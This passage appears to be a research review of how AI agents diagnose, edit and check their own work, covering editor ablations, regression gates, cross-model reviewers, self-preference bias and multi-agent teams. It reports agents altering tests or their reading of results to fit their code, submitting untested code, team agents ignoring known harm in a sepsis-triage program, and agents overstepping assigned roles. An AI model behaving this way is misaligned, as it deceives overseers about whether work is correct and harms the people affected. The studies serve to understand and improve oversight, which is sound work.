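In a second study, Rong He fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, measured results on held-out questions, and kept the editor from changing the answer-format line. The editor saw either the target failure, another failure from the same category, or one from a different category. The study covered Qwen3-4B, Microsoft's similarly small Phi-4-mini, and an agent that answers questions about a simulated shop by writing short programs. One of the bugs planted in the shop agent made it read only the first page of a customer's orders, much like the fault in the invented shop.

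Qwen's repair rate was 20.0 points higher (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8) when it was shown the target's own failure rather than another failure from the same category. For Phi the rise was 6.7 points, which might be due to chance. The shop agent showed no difference, because failures of the same kind came from the same bug and any one of them was enough to identify it.

The next table covers edits restricted to one part of the playbook or code. Each cell gives the share of targets repaired, then the change in held-out accuracy, in points.

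| Failure shown to the editor | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 69%; +1.8 | 35%; −0.4 | 56%; +11.2 |
| Another from the same category | 41%; +1.6 | 32%; +0.6 | 54%; +11.1 |
| One from a different category | 31%; +1.9 | 29%; +2.1 | 17%; +6.6 |

Relevant feedback more than doubled Qwen's repair rate but did not improve its accuracy on new questions. For the shop agent, it added 4.6 points on new questions. The difference probably comes from the kinds of failures each had. The shop agent's failures came from a few bugs that an editor could fix in one place. Most of Qwen's remaining failures were reasoning slips, and an instruction written to address one slip did not help with others.

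These edits also had help that a real editor would lack. Rong He used knowledge of the target to choose which part to edit, and for the shop agent that meant knowing which function contained the bug. That choice alone gave the editor a lot of information. After seeing an irrelevant failure, Qwen could edit only the arithmetic part of the playbook in one condition, and it repaired 65% of the held-out questions that the planted rounding rule had spoiled. It repaired 8% when it saw the same failures but could rewrite everything.

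### Naming the faulty part and screening the result

The natural follow-up is to let the editor find the faulty part itself. Rong He compared this with editing a random part unrelated to the failure, and with a simple gate for regressions. The gate gave the editor up to three attempts and kept the first version whose score on a separate set of questions was no lower than the parent's. These are the average changes in held-out accuracy, in points:

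| Method | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole playbook | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Rewrite the whole playbook, with screening | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Edit a random unrelated part | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Edit the part that the editor named | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Edit the part that the editor named, with screening | +3.7 | +3.2 |

For Qwen, locating the fault helped more than screening edits, and screening added nothing once the editor had located the fault. For Phi, naming the faulty part gave no benefit, but screening helped by rejecting harmful edits. It cut the share of right answers that Phi's targeted edits broke from 15.0% to 7.9%. This may mean that screening matters most where diagnosis is poor. But changing only the whitespace in Phi's prompt could move its score by up to 4.2 points, so the Phi results are little more than suggestive.

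None of this mattered much over a longer run. With the planted rounding rule in the playbook, eight rounds of whole rewrites gained 14.5 points on held-out questions, and eight rounds of targeted edits gained 13.3. GEPA, an established prompt optimizer with a similar testing budget, gained 14.4. All three improved by removing the rule. With the clean playbook, none gained more than 0.6 points on average. Given several attempts and a gate, whole rewrites caught up with targeted edits, at least when there was a single large fault to find.

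### Making a diagnosis answerable

In the number-words cases, a wrong explanation had no consequences for the editor. Two systems try to change that, one by checking what a diagnosis predicts and the other by checking what it cites.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches a prediction to every edit of a coding agent's harness. The system runs the coding agent at least twice on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. A debugging agent reads the runs and writes a report on each task, giving the root cause of any failure. An editing agent then changes the harness and records, for each change, the evidence, the supposed cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. After the next round of runs, the system compares these lists with the results and reverts changes that didn't work. All three agents use the same model,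 GPT-5.4, so they are separated by role and context.

Over nine rounds, 33.7% of the tasks that the editor expected to fix were fixed, and it had listed 51.4% of all the tasks that were fixed. Random lists of the same length would have scored 6.5% and 10.6%. The editor was much worse at predicting which tasks would break. Of the tasks it flagged as at risk, 11.8% broke, and it had flagged 11.1% of all the tasks that broke, compared with about 5.5% for random lists on both measures.

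The fivefold advantage on fixes overstates the editor's skill at predicting them, because the random lists seem to draw on all 89 tasks, most of which the agent already passed and so could not be fixed. The baseline figures imply about six newly fixed tasks per round. If some 25 tasks were failing, a random guess restricted to those would be right about 24% of the time, and the editor's 33.7% is about 1.4 times that. A correct prediction also doesn't establish what fixed the task, because several edits go in together and any of them, or luck, may have been responsible.

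Unlike a final score, though, the records show that the editor could explain why a change should help but could predict very little of what it would break. This fits the lopsided results of the clean-playbook study. A pipeline that relies on the proposer's own list of risks to decide what to retest will miss most regressions.

The system's pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds. Lin, Liu and colleagues chose the best version by its score on the same 89 tasks they used for diagnosis, so some of the gain is probably overfitting or luck. Without further changes, the harness also gained 5.1 to 10.1 points on the same tasks with models from three other companies, but only 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers did not run the loop without the predictions, so it is unknown how much the predictions contributed.

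Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, check the diagnosis before anyone acts on it. Their system improves agents that write secure code. Before each edit, a diagnoser with read-only access studies the failures and must return a statement of the problem, one to three concrete examples and a piece of evidence from the run records. Vague causes such as "the model made a mistake" don't count. An ordinary program, not a language model, then confirms that the cited file comes from the agent's own runs and that the diagnosis quotes at least 24 characters of it word for word. If the check fails, the diagnoser gets one more try. If that fails too, the editor proceeds without the diagnosis.

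This rules out invented evidence with almost no extra work, but it doesn't rule out a wrong explanation of a real quotation. The editor that misread the number-words failures could have quoted the playbook's rule and the agent's answer accurately and still drawn the wrong conclusion. Skipping the edit might also be safer than the fallback of making it unguided, since the editors in the controlled study did the most damage when they had no evidence.

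In another Harmony Harness safeguard, a language model judges whether each edit overfits. It sees the edit and the diagnosis but not the failure records, because Yu and colleagues think a judge that has seen a real failure can find a principled reason for any edit that addresses it. That worry is sensible, but the diagnosis could supply such a reason just as easily. They describe a way to test the judge by planting overfitted edits but give no detection rates. They also report no run without the quotation check.

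### What diagnosis adds to selection

The clearest ablations come from prompt optimization. *SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides each edit between two calls to the same large model. In the attribution call, the model identifies which step of the prompt is at fault and why. In the patch call, it writes the change. Both calls receive the same evidence, including examples that the previous edit fixed or broke. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, then uses the optimized prompts.

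Ma and colleagues removed the attribution call in one version. In another, they kept the evidence but picked the part to edit at random. In a third, they kept attribution but used random current errors in place of the examples that the last edit had broken. The table shows average accuracy on held-out questions from five tasks and the number of training examples fixed and broken per hundred proposed edits.

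| Version | Accuracy | Fixed | Broken | Edits that fixed more than they broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.1% | 7.5 | 5.0 | 61% |
| No attribution call | 58.0% | 8.0 | 7.3 | 47% |
| Random part to edit | 57.4% | 4.8 | 6.5 | 34% |
| Random errors as evidence | 59.9% | 6.3 | 5.5 | 51% |

Without attribution, the edits fixed slightly more examples but broke many more. The patch call changed several steps at once, and the final prompts were about twice as long. So attribution helped mainly by keeping edits from breaking examples. Editing one randomly chosen place did worst of all, so confining the edit to one place was not enough by itself. However, random choices may also include more drastic changes, such as deleting a whole step, than the model would normally pick.

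The differences in accuracy are modest given that each version was run only three times, with standard deviations of around two points. Removing the archive of alternative prompts, so that the system always worked from the current best, lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, more than removing attribution did. Here too, search and selection contributed at least as much to accuracy as diagnosis did.

Other results suggest that the content of the feedback hardly matters. In *Textual Gradients Are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave prompt optimizers deliberately wrong labels. According to He, the optimizers did about as well as with correct labels, and Melcer and colleagues attributed the gains to generic instructions and selection on validation data. This is compatible with the SEPO results if a wrong label does less harm than a wrong diagnosis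 of which part of the prompt to edit. An optimizer given a wrong answer can still identify the type of question and add sound general advice, and a gate will discard the advice that fails, but an editor sent to the wrong part of a prompt has little chance of making a useful change.

On this evidence, diagnosis helps most when many failures share one cause that the editor can change. It then identifies what to change and keeps the editor from altering the rest. When the remaining failures are unrelated slips, as with the clean playbook, a good diagnosis of one barely helps on new questions. Selection can make up for weak diagnosis, but only by testing more candidates. A gate needs fewer trials to find a good proposal when 61% of proposals do more good than harm than when 34% do. This difference matters more under a strict gate, where every test uses up fresh questions or part of the error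 budget, than under a greedy one.

None of these studies shows that a separate component should diagnose failures. The most clearly targeted edits came from a model that diagnosed and edited in a single reply, and SEPO's two calls use the same model and evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the strictest separation of the three, and its edits showed no detectable targeting, but it also uses different models and tasks and requires proposals to be general. A fair test would keep one pipeline fixed, giving half the editors only the written proposal and the other half both the proposal and the failed run.

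## Experiments on separating the author from the checker

*Cleanroom Software Development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1987) tested this separation on human programmers. It compared fifteen three-person teams that each wrote a version of the same system, in 800 to 2,300 lines of code. Ten teams used Cleanroom, a method in which programmers never run their own program. They check it by reading and reasoning, then hand it to an independent tester, who runs it on inputs that resemble real use. The other five teams tested their own work. The Cleanroom programs met the requirements more fully and passed a larger share of the realistic tests. All ten Cleanroom teams made every scheduled delivery, compared with two of the other five. But Cleanroom also includes formal specification and systematic reading, so the independent tester may not have caused these differences.

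Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, found that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Working separately didn't help with the parts of the problem that many people found hard.

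### Agents that test their own code

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied how agents check their own work in finite element analysis, in which engineers divide a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends or vibrates. A wrong program in this field can run without errors and produce plausible figures. Six models attempted 17 programming tasks five times each, in two harnesses, and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of the 926 runs that ended in a submission, 249 failed an independent evaluation, even though the agent had checked its code in every one of them.

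Three language models classified what was wrong with those checks, and a fourth settled their disagreements, which arose in 145 of the 249 cases. In 71 failures (28.5%), the tests shared an error or an unexamined assumption with the code. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a property of a metal and used the same misinterpretation to work out its tests' expected results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks. Sion and April had warned of this kind of misreading.

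Narrow testing was more common. In 73.1% of the failures, the tests covered too few cases, and in 70.3% they checked only general properties that a wrong program can also have. One run could have several faults. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted shape. In 12.0% of the failures, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code. These figures cover only failed submissions. They don't show how much risk a narrow test adds, because successful runs may have had equally narrow tests.

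A separate tester could help with all of these faults, but only if it correctly reads what the author misread in the specification or tries cases the author left out.

### A tester that cannot read the source

Hamdi and colleagues then divided the work between a coder and a tester, which both received the specification but worked in separate conversations. The tester was given a compiled program that it could run but not read, and wrote its tests from the specification. The coder received written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. The tester reran its tests on each new version, and only the tester could submit the program. The experiment therefore combined role, context, information and permission separation. It also used model separation, because one agent was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

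The main measure is the chance that three attempts at a task all succeed. Hamdi and colleagues estimate it from five attempts. If three of the five succeed, the task scores 10%, because only one of the ten possible sets of three contains no failure.

| Model writing the code | How it worked | Correct programs out of 85 | Chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | One response, without running code | 67 | 65.9% |
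| Claude Opus 5 | Tested its own code, simple harness | 73 | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Tested its own code, OpenHands harness | 72 | 78.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One response, without running code | 74 | 79.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra as tester | 75 | 84.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One response, without running code | 70 | 68.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 as tester | 79 | 88.8% |

The abstract reports 88.8% for the best pair and 77.1% for Opus 5 in the simple harness, but Opus 5 was not in either pair, and 77.1% is not the best single-model score. Astra gained 20.0 points over its own solo score, and Fable gained 5.3. Fable's gain amounts to one more correct program in 85. Its consistency score rose by more than that suggests because its failures were spread over fewer tasks.

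Astra's gain is much larger, but its solo score comes from a single response, whereas the paired coder could run and revise its code. For Opus 5, the ability to run and revise code added 11 to 13 points without a separate tester. Hamdi and colleagues did not run Astra or Fable as a single agent or pair either model with a copy of itself, so it is unclear how much the separate tester contributed. They call the test exploratory and recommend a comparison with single agents on the same computing budget.

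One run shows what a tester can add. Fable wrote a program for rubber-like materials that matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its fifteen tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved every point on the boundary by the same amount, and the interior didn't move with it as it should have. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation. But Fable had also solved the same task alone in four of five attempts.

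The testers also approved 16 wrong programs. Fifteen came from two tasks in which the coder had to derive the formulas for a difficult triangular element that engineers use to model thin plates. When Hamdi and colleagues supplied those formulas, both pairs solved the plate task every time. In a separate exercise, Fable and Astra had each written tests for this element that rejected every deliberately faulty version, but the coders' real mistakes still got through. Like Knight and Leveson's students, different authors seem to have had trouble with the same part of the problem.

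Giving the tester sole control of submission also prevented agents from submitting untested code. In 15 of the 249 single-agent failures, the agent had changed its code after testing and submitted the new version without testing it. All but one of these happened in the simple harness, which required only that the agent's last run had finished without an error. An ordinary program that compares the submitted file with the tested one would also prevent this, without a second agent.

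### The same model in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tried to isolate the effect of context by using one model throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each then received five planted errors, such as one that made a business-day calculator count Saturdays. The same model reviewed every piece in four ways, three times per way.

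In the next table, precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error. Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Type of review | What the reviewer has | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The whole conversation that produced the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Repeated self-review | The same conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
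| Informed sub-agent | A fresh session with the original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh session clearly outperformed only the repeated self-review. Its 1.5-point lead over a single self-review could easily be due to chance, and its lead over the informed sub-agent is borderline. Developers therefore have some reason to use a fresh session for a second review, but little evidence that they should use one for the first.

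The case for the fresh session was stronger in the paper's first version. Song reported that the fresh session had come first in all three runs, but a later audit showed that it had done so only in the first run. Song also dropped one run of single self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not have been genuine model output. With that run included, the fresh session would have had a statistically significant lead over all three alternatives.

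Language also complicates the comparison. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones mostly in English, which may be the model's stronger language. But the scoring program matched findings against Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. Song did not measure either effect.

A reviewer with the original request did no better than one without it, but a reader could find many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, in the work itself. The result is a poor argument for withholding the specification from a checker, because a checker without it can't tell when a well-written program does the wrong job.

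### A different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same thirty pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's first version mislabelled two of the older conditions, listing the fresh session as having the original request and the informed sub-agent as sharing the author's context. Correcting the labels allows a comparison of reviewers that had the same information. The next table gives F1 scores for reviewers that all worked in fresh sessions.

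| Reviewer | Original request and the work | The work alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the work | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

Given only the work, GPT-5.4 scored 3.5 points higher than the author's model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Flash scored lower than the author's model, so a different model is not automatically a better checker.

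The argument for a second model is stronger when there are two reviews. In the first run, two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 planted errors between them, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. That difference is statistically solid for this run, but this was also a good run for Opus 4.6. It found 56 errors in a single review, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus 4.6 reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

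However, GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. A difference of six errors is too small to show that mixing models helped. Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Opus 4.6 reviews could therefore come from including GPT-5.4.

The two models also missed many of the same errors. Opus 4.6 missed 94 of the 150 errors in the first run and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. Some errors are probably harder for any reviewer to spot.

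The results for code differ from the overall ones. On the ten pieces of code, the author's own model in a fresh session scored 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, the author's model scored 24.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored more than 40% with or without the request. Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten pieces of each kind is a very small sample, but the differences are a reason not to assume that the overall ranking applies to software.

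A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge. A keyword search attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. In most of those, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. The same problem is likely when an older model checks code written for a newer library.

### Reviewers that can rewrite the draft

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how review affects whether programs work. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer was given the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to return a complete final program. Programs counted as correct if they passed hidden tests.

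| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Review improved GPT-5.5's drafts, whichever model was the reviewer. Claude's drafts were unchanged in quality when Claude reviewed them and got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. The improvements in GPT-5.5's drafts are clearly statistically significant, but the decline in Claude's is barely significant.

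Part of the difference comes from how many drafts already worked. Claude's drafts included ten failures and 106 working programs. A reviewer that fixes three of those failures must break fewer than 3% of the working programs to do any good, and GPT-5.5 broke 12%. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it could have broken up to 31% of the working programs before cancelling out its 26 repairs. A reviewer therefore has to be more careful when the author is better, as with the clean playbook in He's controlled study.

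None of the reviewed versions beat Claude working alone, which solved 106 problems. Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts solved 104, at about $0.44 per problem instead of $0.23. A reviewer that threw away every draft and solved the problem from scratch would have done about as well. The 21-problem improvement may therefore come mostly from Claude's ability to solve the problems rather than from checking.

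GPT-5.5's gain from reviewing its own drafts may come from the fresh session or from the extra time a review gives it. It can't come from a stronger model, because GPT-5.5 both wrote and reviewed the drafts. GPT-5.5 took about 39 seconds on a draft, compared with about 86 for Claude, and a second pass raised GPT-5.5's total to 68. A useful control would give GPT-5.5 the extra half-minute on its first attempt, or have it review the draft in the session where it wrote it, but Xiang and colleagues did neither.

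They read some of the changed programs and found that helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones often replaced a sound design. In one case, GPT-5.5 discarded a working method for finding medians and wrote another that failed. The instructions encouraged such rewrites because they called for a final program every time and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed a change. The reviewer therefore acted as a second author, and nothing compared its version with the first. Sion and April's ban on repairs by the verifier would have prevented these regressions, but someone else would have had to make the helpful repairs.

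### One session with several roles, or several sessions

*EnRealWorld* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares role instructions in a single session with full separation of the roles. The system builds simulated scenes in which objects fall, collide and respond to robots. In this test, it built them from videos. A Manager maintains the list of requirements, an Engineer builds the scene, and a Researcher plans physical tests, such as removing a support to see whether the object on top falls. The Researcher derives these tests from the original input and has no access to the Engineer's unfinished work.

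The ablation used GPT-6.1 Sol for every role and covered 39 tasks. Scores are out of 100.

| Version | Overall | Task function | Geometry | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 46.00 | 26.8 | 64.5 | 46.7 |
| Special tools, one session | 46.75 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 45.6 |
| Role instructions, one session | 51.46 | 39.7 | 67.6 | 47.0 |
| Role instructions and tools, one session | 50.67 | 38.8 | 65.8 | 47.4 |
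| Full system with separate sessions | 53.55 | 53.2 | 60.1 | 47.3 |

Role instructions in one session produced 5.5 of the full system's 7.6-point gain, a large share for the easiest kind of separation to set up. An agent that has to write down the requirements and plan tests may do better work even if the same session later judges the result.

The fairest test of separate sessions compares the full system with the version that had the same instructions and tools in one session. The full system's overall score was 2.9 points higher, which could be chance with 39 tasks. Within that overall score, the component for whether the scene performed its task was 14.4 points higher, while the geometry component was 5.7 points lower. This would make sense if independent physical tests led the Engineer to make scenes that worked better but had worse geometry.

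Guo and colleagues argue that several roles in one context interfere with one another and let the session skip its checks. This is plausible, but the full system added isolated contexts, limits on information and a joint review before delivery all at once. Any of these, or the extra computation from running three agents, could have raised the function score.

### Whether models defend their own work

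One common explanation for poor self-review is that a model is reluctant to admit faults in its own writing. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using drafts that broke a rule a program could check, such as a requirement to write entirely in capitals or include a given word. For each draft, they prepared one small edit that fixed the fault and broke no other rule, according to the checking program. The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit, and a different model faced the same choice in a fresh session.

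Across 85 drafts from four models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writing models to 2.7 points more, so there was no sign that they protected their own drafts. When they rejected a fix, they almost always pointed to a flaw. The reason given for rejecting one limerick edit was that it included the required name but spoiled the rhyme scheme. The checking program didn't test for rhyme, so some of these rejections may have been sensible.

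The fresh judge always came from a different model family, and some families were much stricter than others. The fresh judges' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they judged, while the authors' rates all stayed near 15%. A strict set of outside judges could therefore hide some reluctance among authors. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They also used mid-range models and edits that left little room for taste. Most reviewers have to find the fault themselves, which is harder than accepting a fix someone else has found.

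Models do show a preference for their own work when they compare whole answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own.

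Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. A developer can't assume that a model will be lenient with its own work, because some models judge their own work more harshly than that of others.

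Each comparison was a separate query with a neutral prompt, so the bias persisted without the original conversation. Using a different model as the judge might avoid it. Only 3% of the tasks involved code, so the evidence for software is thin. Yang and colleagues also define equal quality by the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge may rate its own answer higher simply because its criteria differ from those of the two scoring models, and it would have written the answer to meet its own criteria.

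That kind of bias would still matter at an acceptance gate. A model that favors long, apologetic replies from the shop's agent will write an edit that calls for them and then approve it, even without any preference for its own work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern when models acting as judges made factual mistakes. These studies support shared standards and shared mistakes as explanations for poor self-review more than they support reluctance to accept correction.

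### Reviewers that reject correct code

An independent reviewer does not help if it finds faults that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models the descriptions of more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one containing a bug. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its description. Of the three prompts used, one asked for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well if the answer was no.

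The next table gives the share of correct programs that three of the models rejected on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35.9% | 58.5% | 34.7% |
| With an explanation | 74.1% | 55.7% | 35.1% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 87.9% | 62.3% | 39.6% |

GPT-4o became stricter with both correct and buggy programs. With the yes-or-no prompt it accepted 3.7% of the buggy programs, and with an explanation it accepted none. If 90 of every 100 proposed changes are correct, a gate with GPT-4o's yes-or-no rates would catch nearly all ten faulty changes but also reject about 32 correct ones, so about three out of four rejections would be mistakes. With the longest prompt, only about 11 of the 90 correct changes would pass.

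In nearly half of the explanations for false rejections, the model alleged an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would reveal it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the description didn't contain. MBPP's descriptions are very short, so it is easy to imagine stricter requirements than they state. The models were also older, and newer ones may be more accurate. In the contest-problem study, Claude Opus 4.7 broke only 3% to 6% of the working programs it reviewed. But GPT-5.5, which was also told to look for bugs and return a corrected program, broke 12% of Claude's working programs.

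Some designs ask a judge to explain itself as a defence against plausible stories. The explanation gives a person something to examine, but asking for it can also lead the model to invent a fault. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the reviewer's fix on tests, and using the results to settle the disagreement. Hamdi and colleagues' tester similarly had to run the program and report which tests failed.

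Models can also write faulty tests. When Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write tests without running them, on average only about half of Fable 5.1's tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. The figure for Astra was 82.6%, although Fable was better at programming. A gate that relies on a separate tester therefore needs a check on the tests, such as running them on a version that already works. Teams should also choose the tester for its skill at testing, which a model's coding score doesn't reliably predict.

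## Tests of agent teams and enforced permissions

In the author-and-checker experiments, one component always had the job of checking. A larger team can divide a project so that each agent builds a part but none has the job of checking whether the parts work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams like this with single agents running on the same model.

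In each team, a project manager split the task into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The other task was to write a news recommender, with a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

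The teams' programs usually caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't predict the loss from a model's general ability or from its results on another task. A program that treats fewer patients comes closer to the cost goal, so a lower safety score doesn't mean worse programming.

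### Who checked and who acted

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents, even though nine agents had the chance. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, left the repair to another agent, or argued that no repair was needed.

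Across the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the original gap. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because they were not assigned at random. The annotating model was also given each run's final score before it read the transcripts, although it had to support every positive label with a quotation.

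On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7% of recommender runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, so they seldom had a known problem to ignore. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a poor explanation of the recommender gap, although it explains the sepsis gap well.

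The next table gives the average change in safety score, in points, compared with the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

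The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, set out requirements for the whole system. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested and repaired their programs more often. The document barely affected testing or repair but probably made the coders more cautious in their own modules. These different effects may be why the combination worked best.

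The effect of the group chat varied widely around its average. On the sepsis task, it added 54 points with Mythos Preview and about zero with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Mutual critique did not reliably help either, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, a fellow coder or the manager, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Reviewers checked one module at a time, and every module could be acceptable even though the finished program missed patients. Telling all eight coders that they were responsible for the whole system also did not reliably help.

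The safety lead's success raises doubts about Sion and April's ban on repairs by the verifier, because the lead could test, judge and edit the program. An equally useful experiment would let the lead block the release but not edit the program.

Agents don't always rely on one another. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), three-agent teams that shared a code repository typically checked one another's claims before acting on them. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that models solving reasoning problems defer to their peers once they have about two.

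### Roles in a prompt and permissions in the system

A model can ignore a role stated only in its prompt. If the shop's reviewer is told not to edit the agent's harness but has a tool for writing files, it can still edit the harness. Permission separation removes the reviewer's file-writing tool.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, measured how often agents did another role's work, such as a code reviewer rewriting the code. They used ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. Agents overstepped their roles at least once in 42.67% of ChatDev tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in 25.33% of MetaGPT tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding examples of correct and incorrect behaviour to the prompts lowered the rates to 25.92% and 18.75%. Both models are small and older, and larger Qwen models overstepped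 less, so the rates for current models are probably lower.

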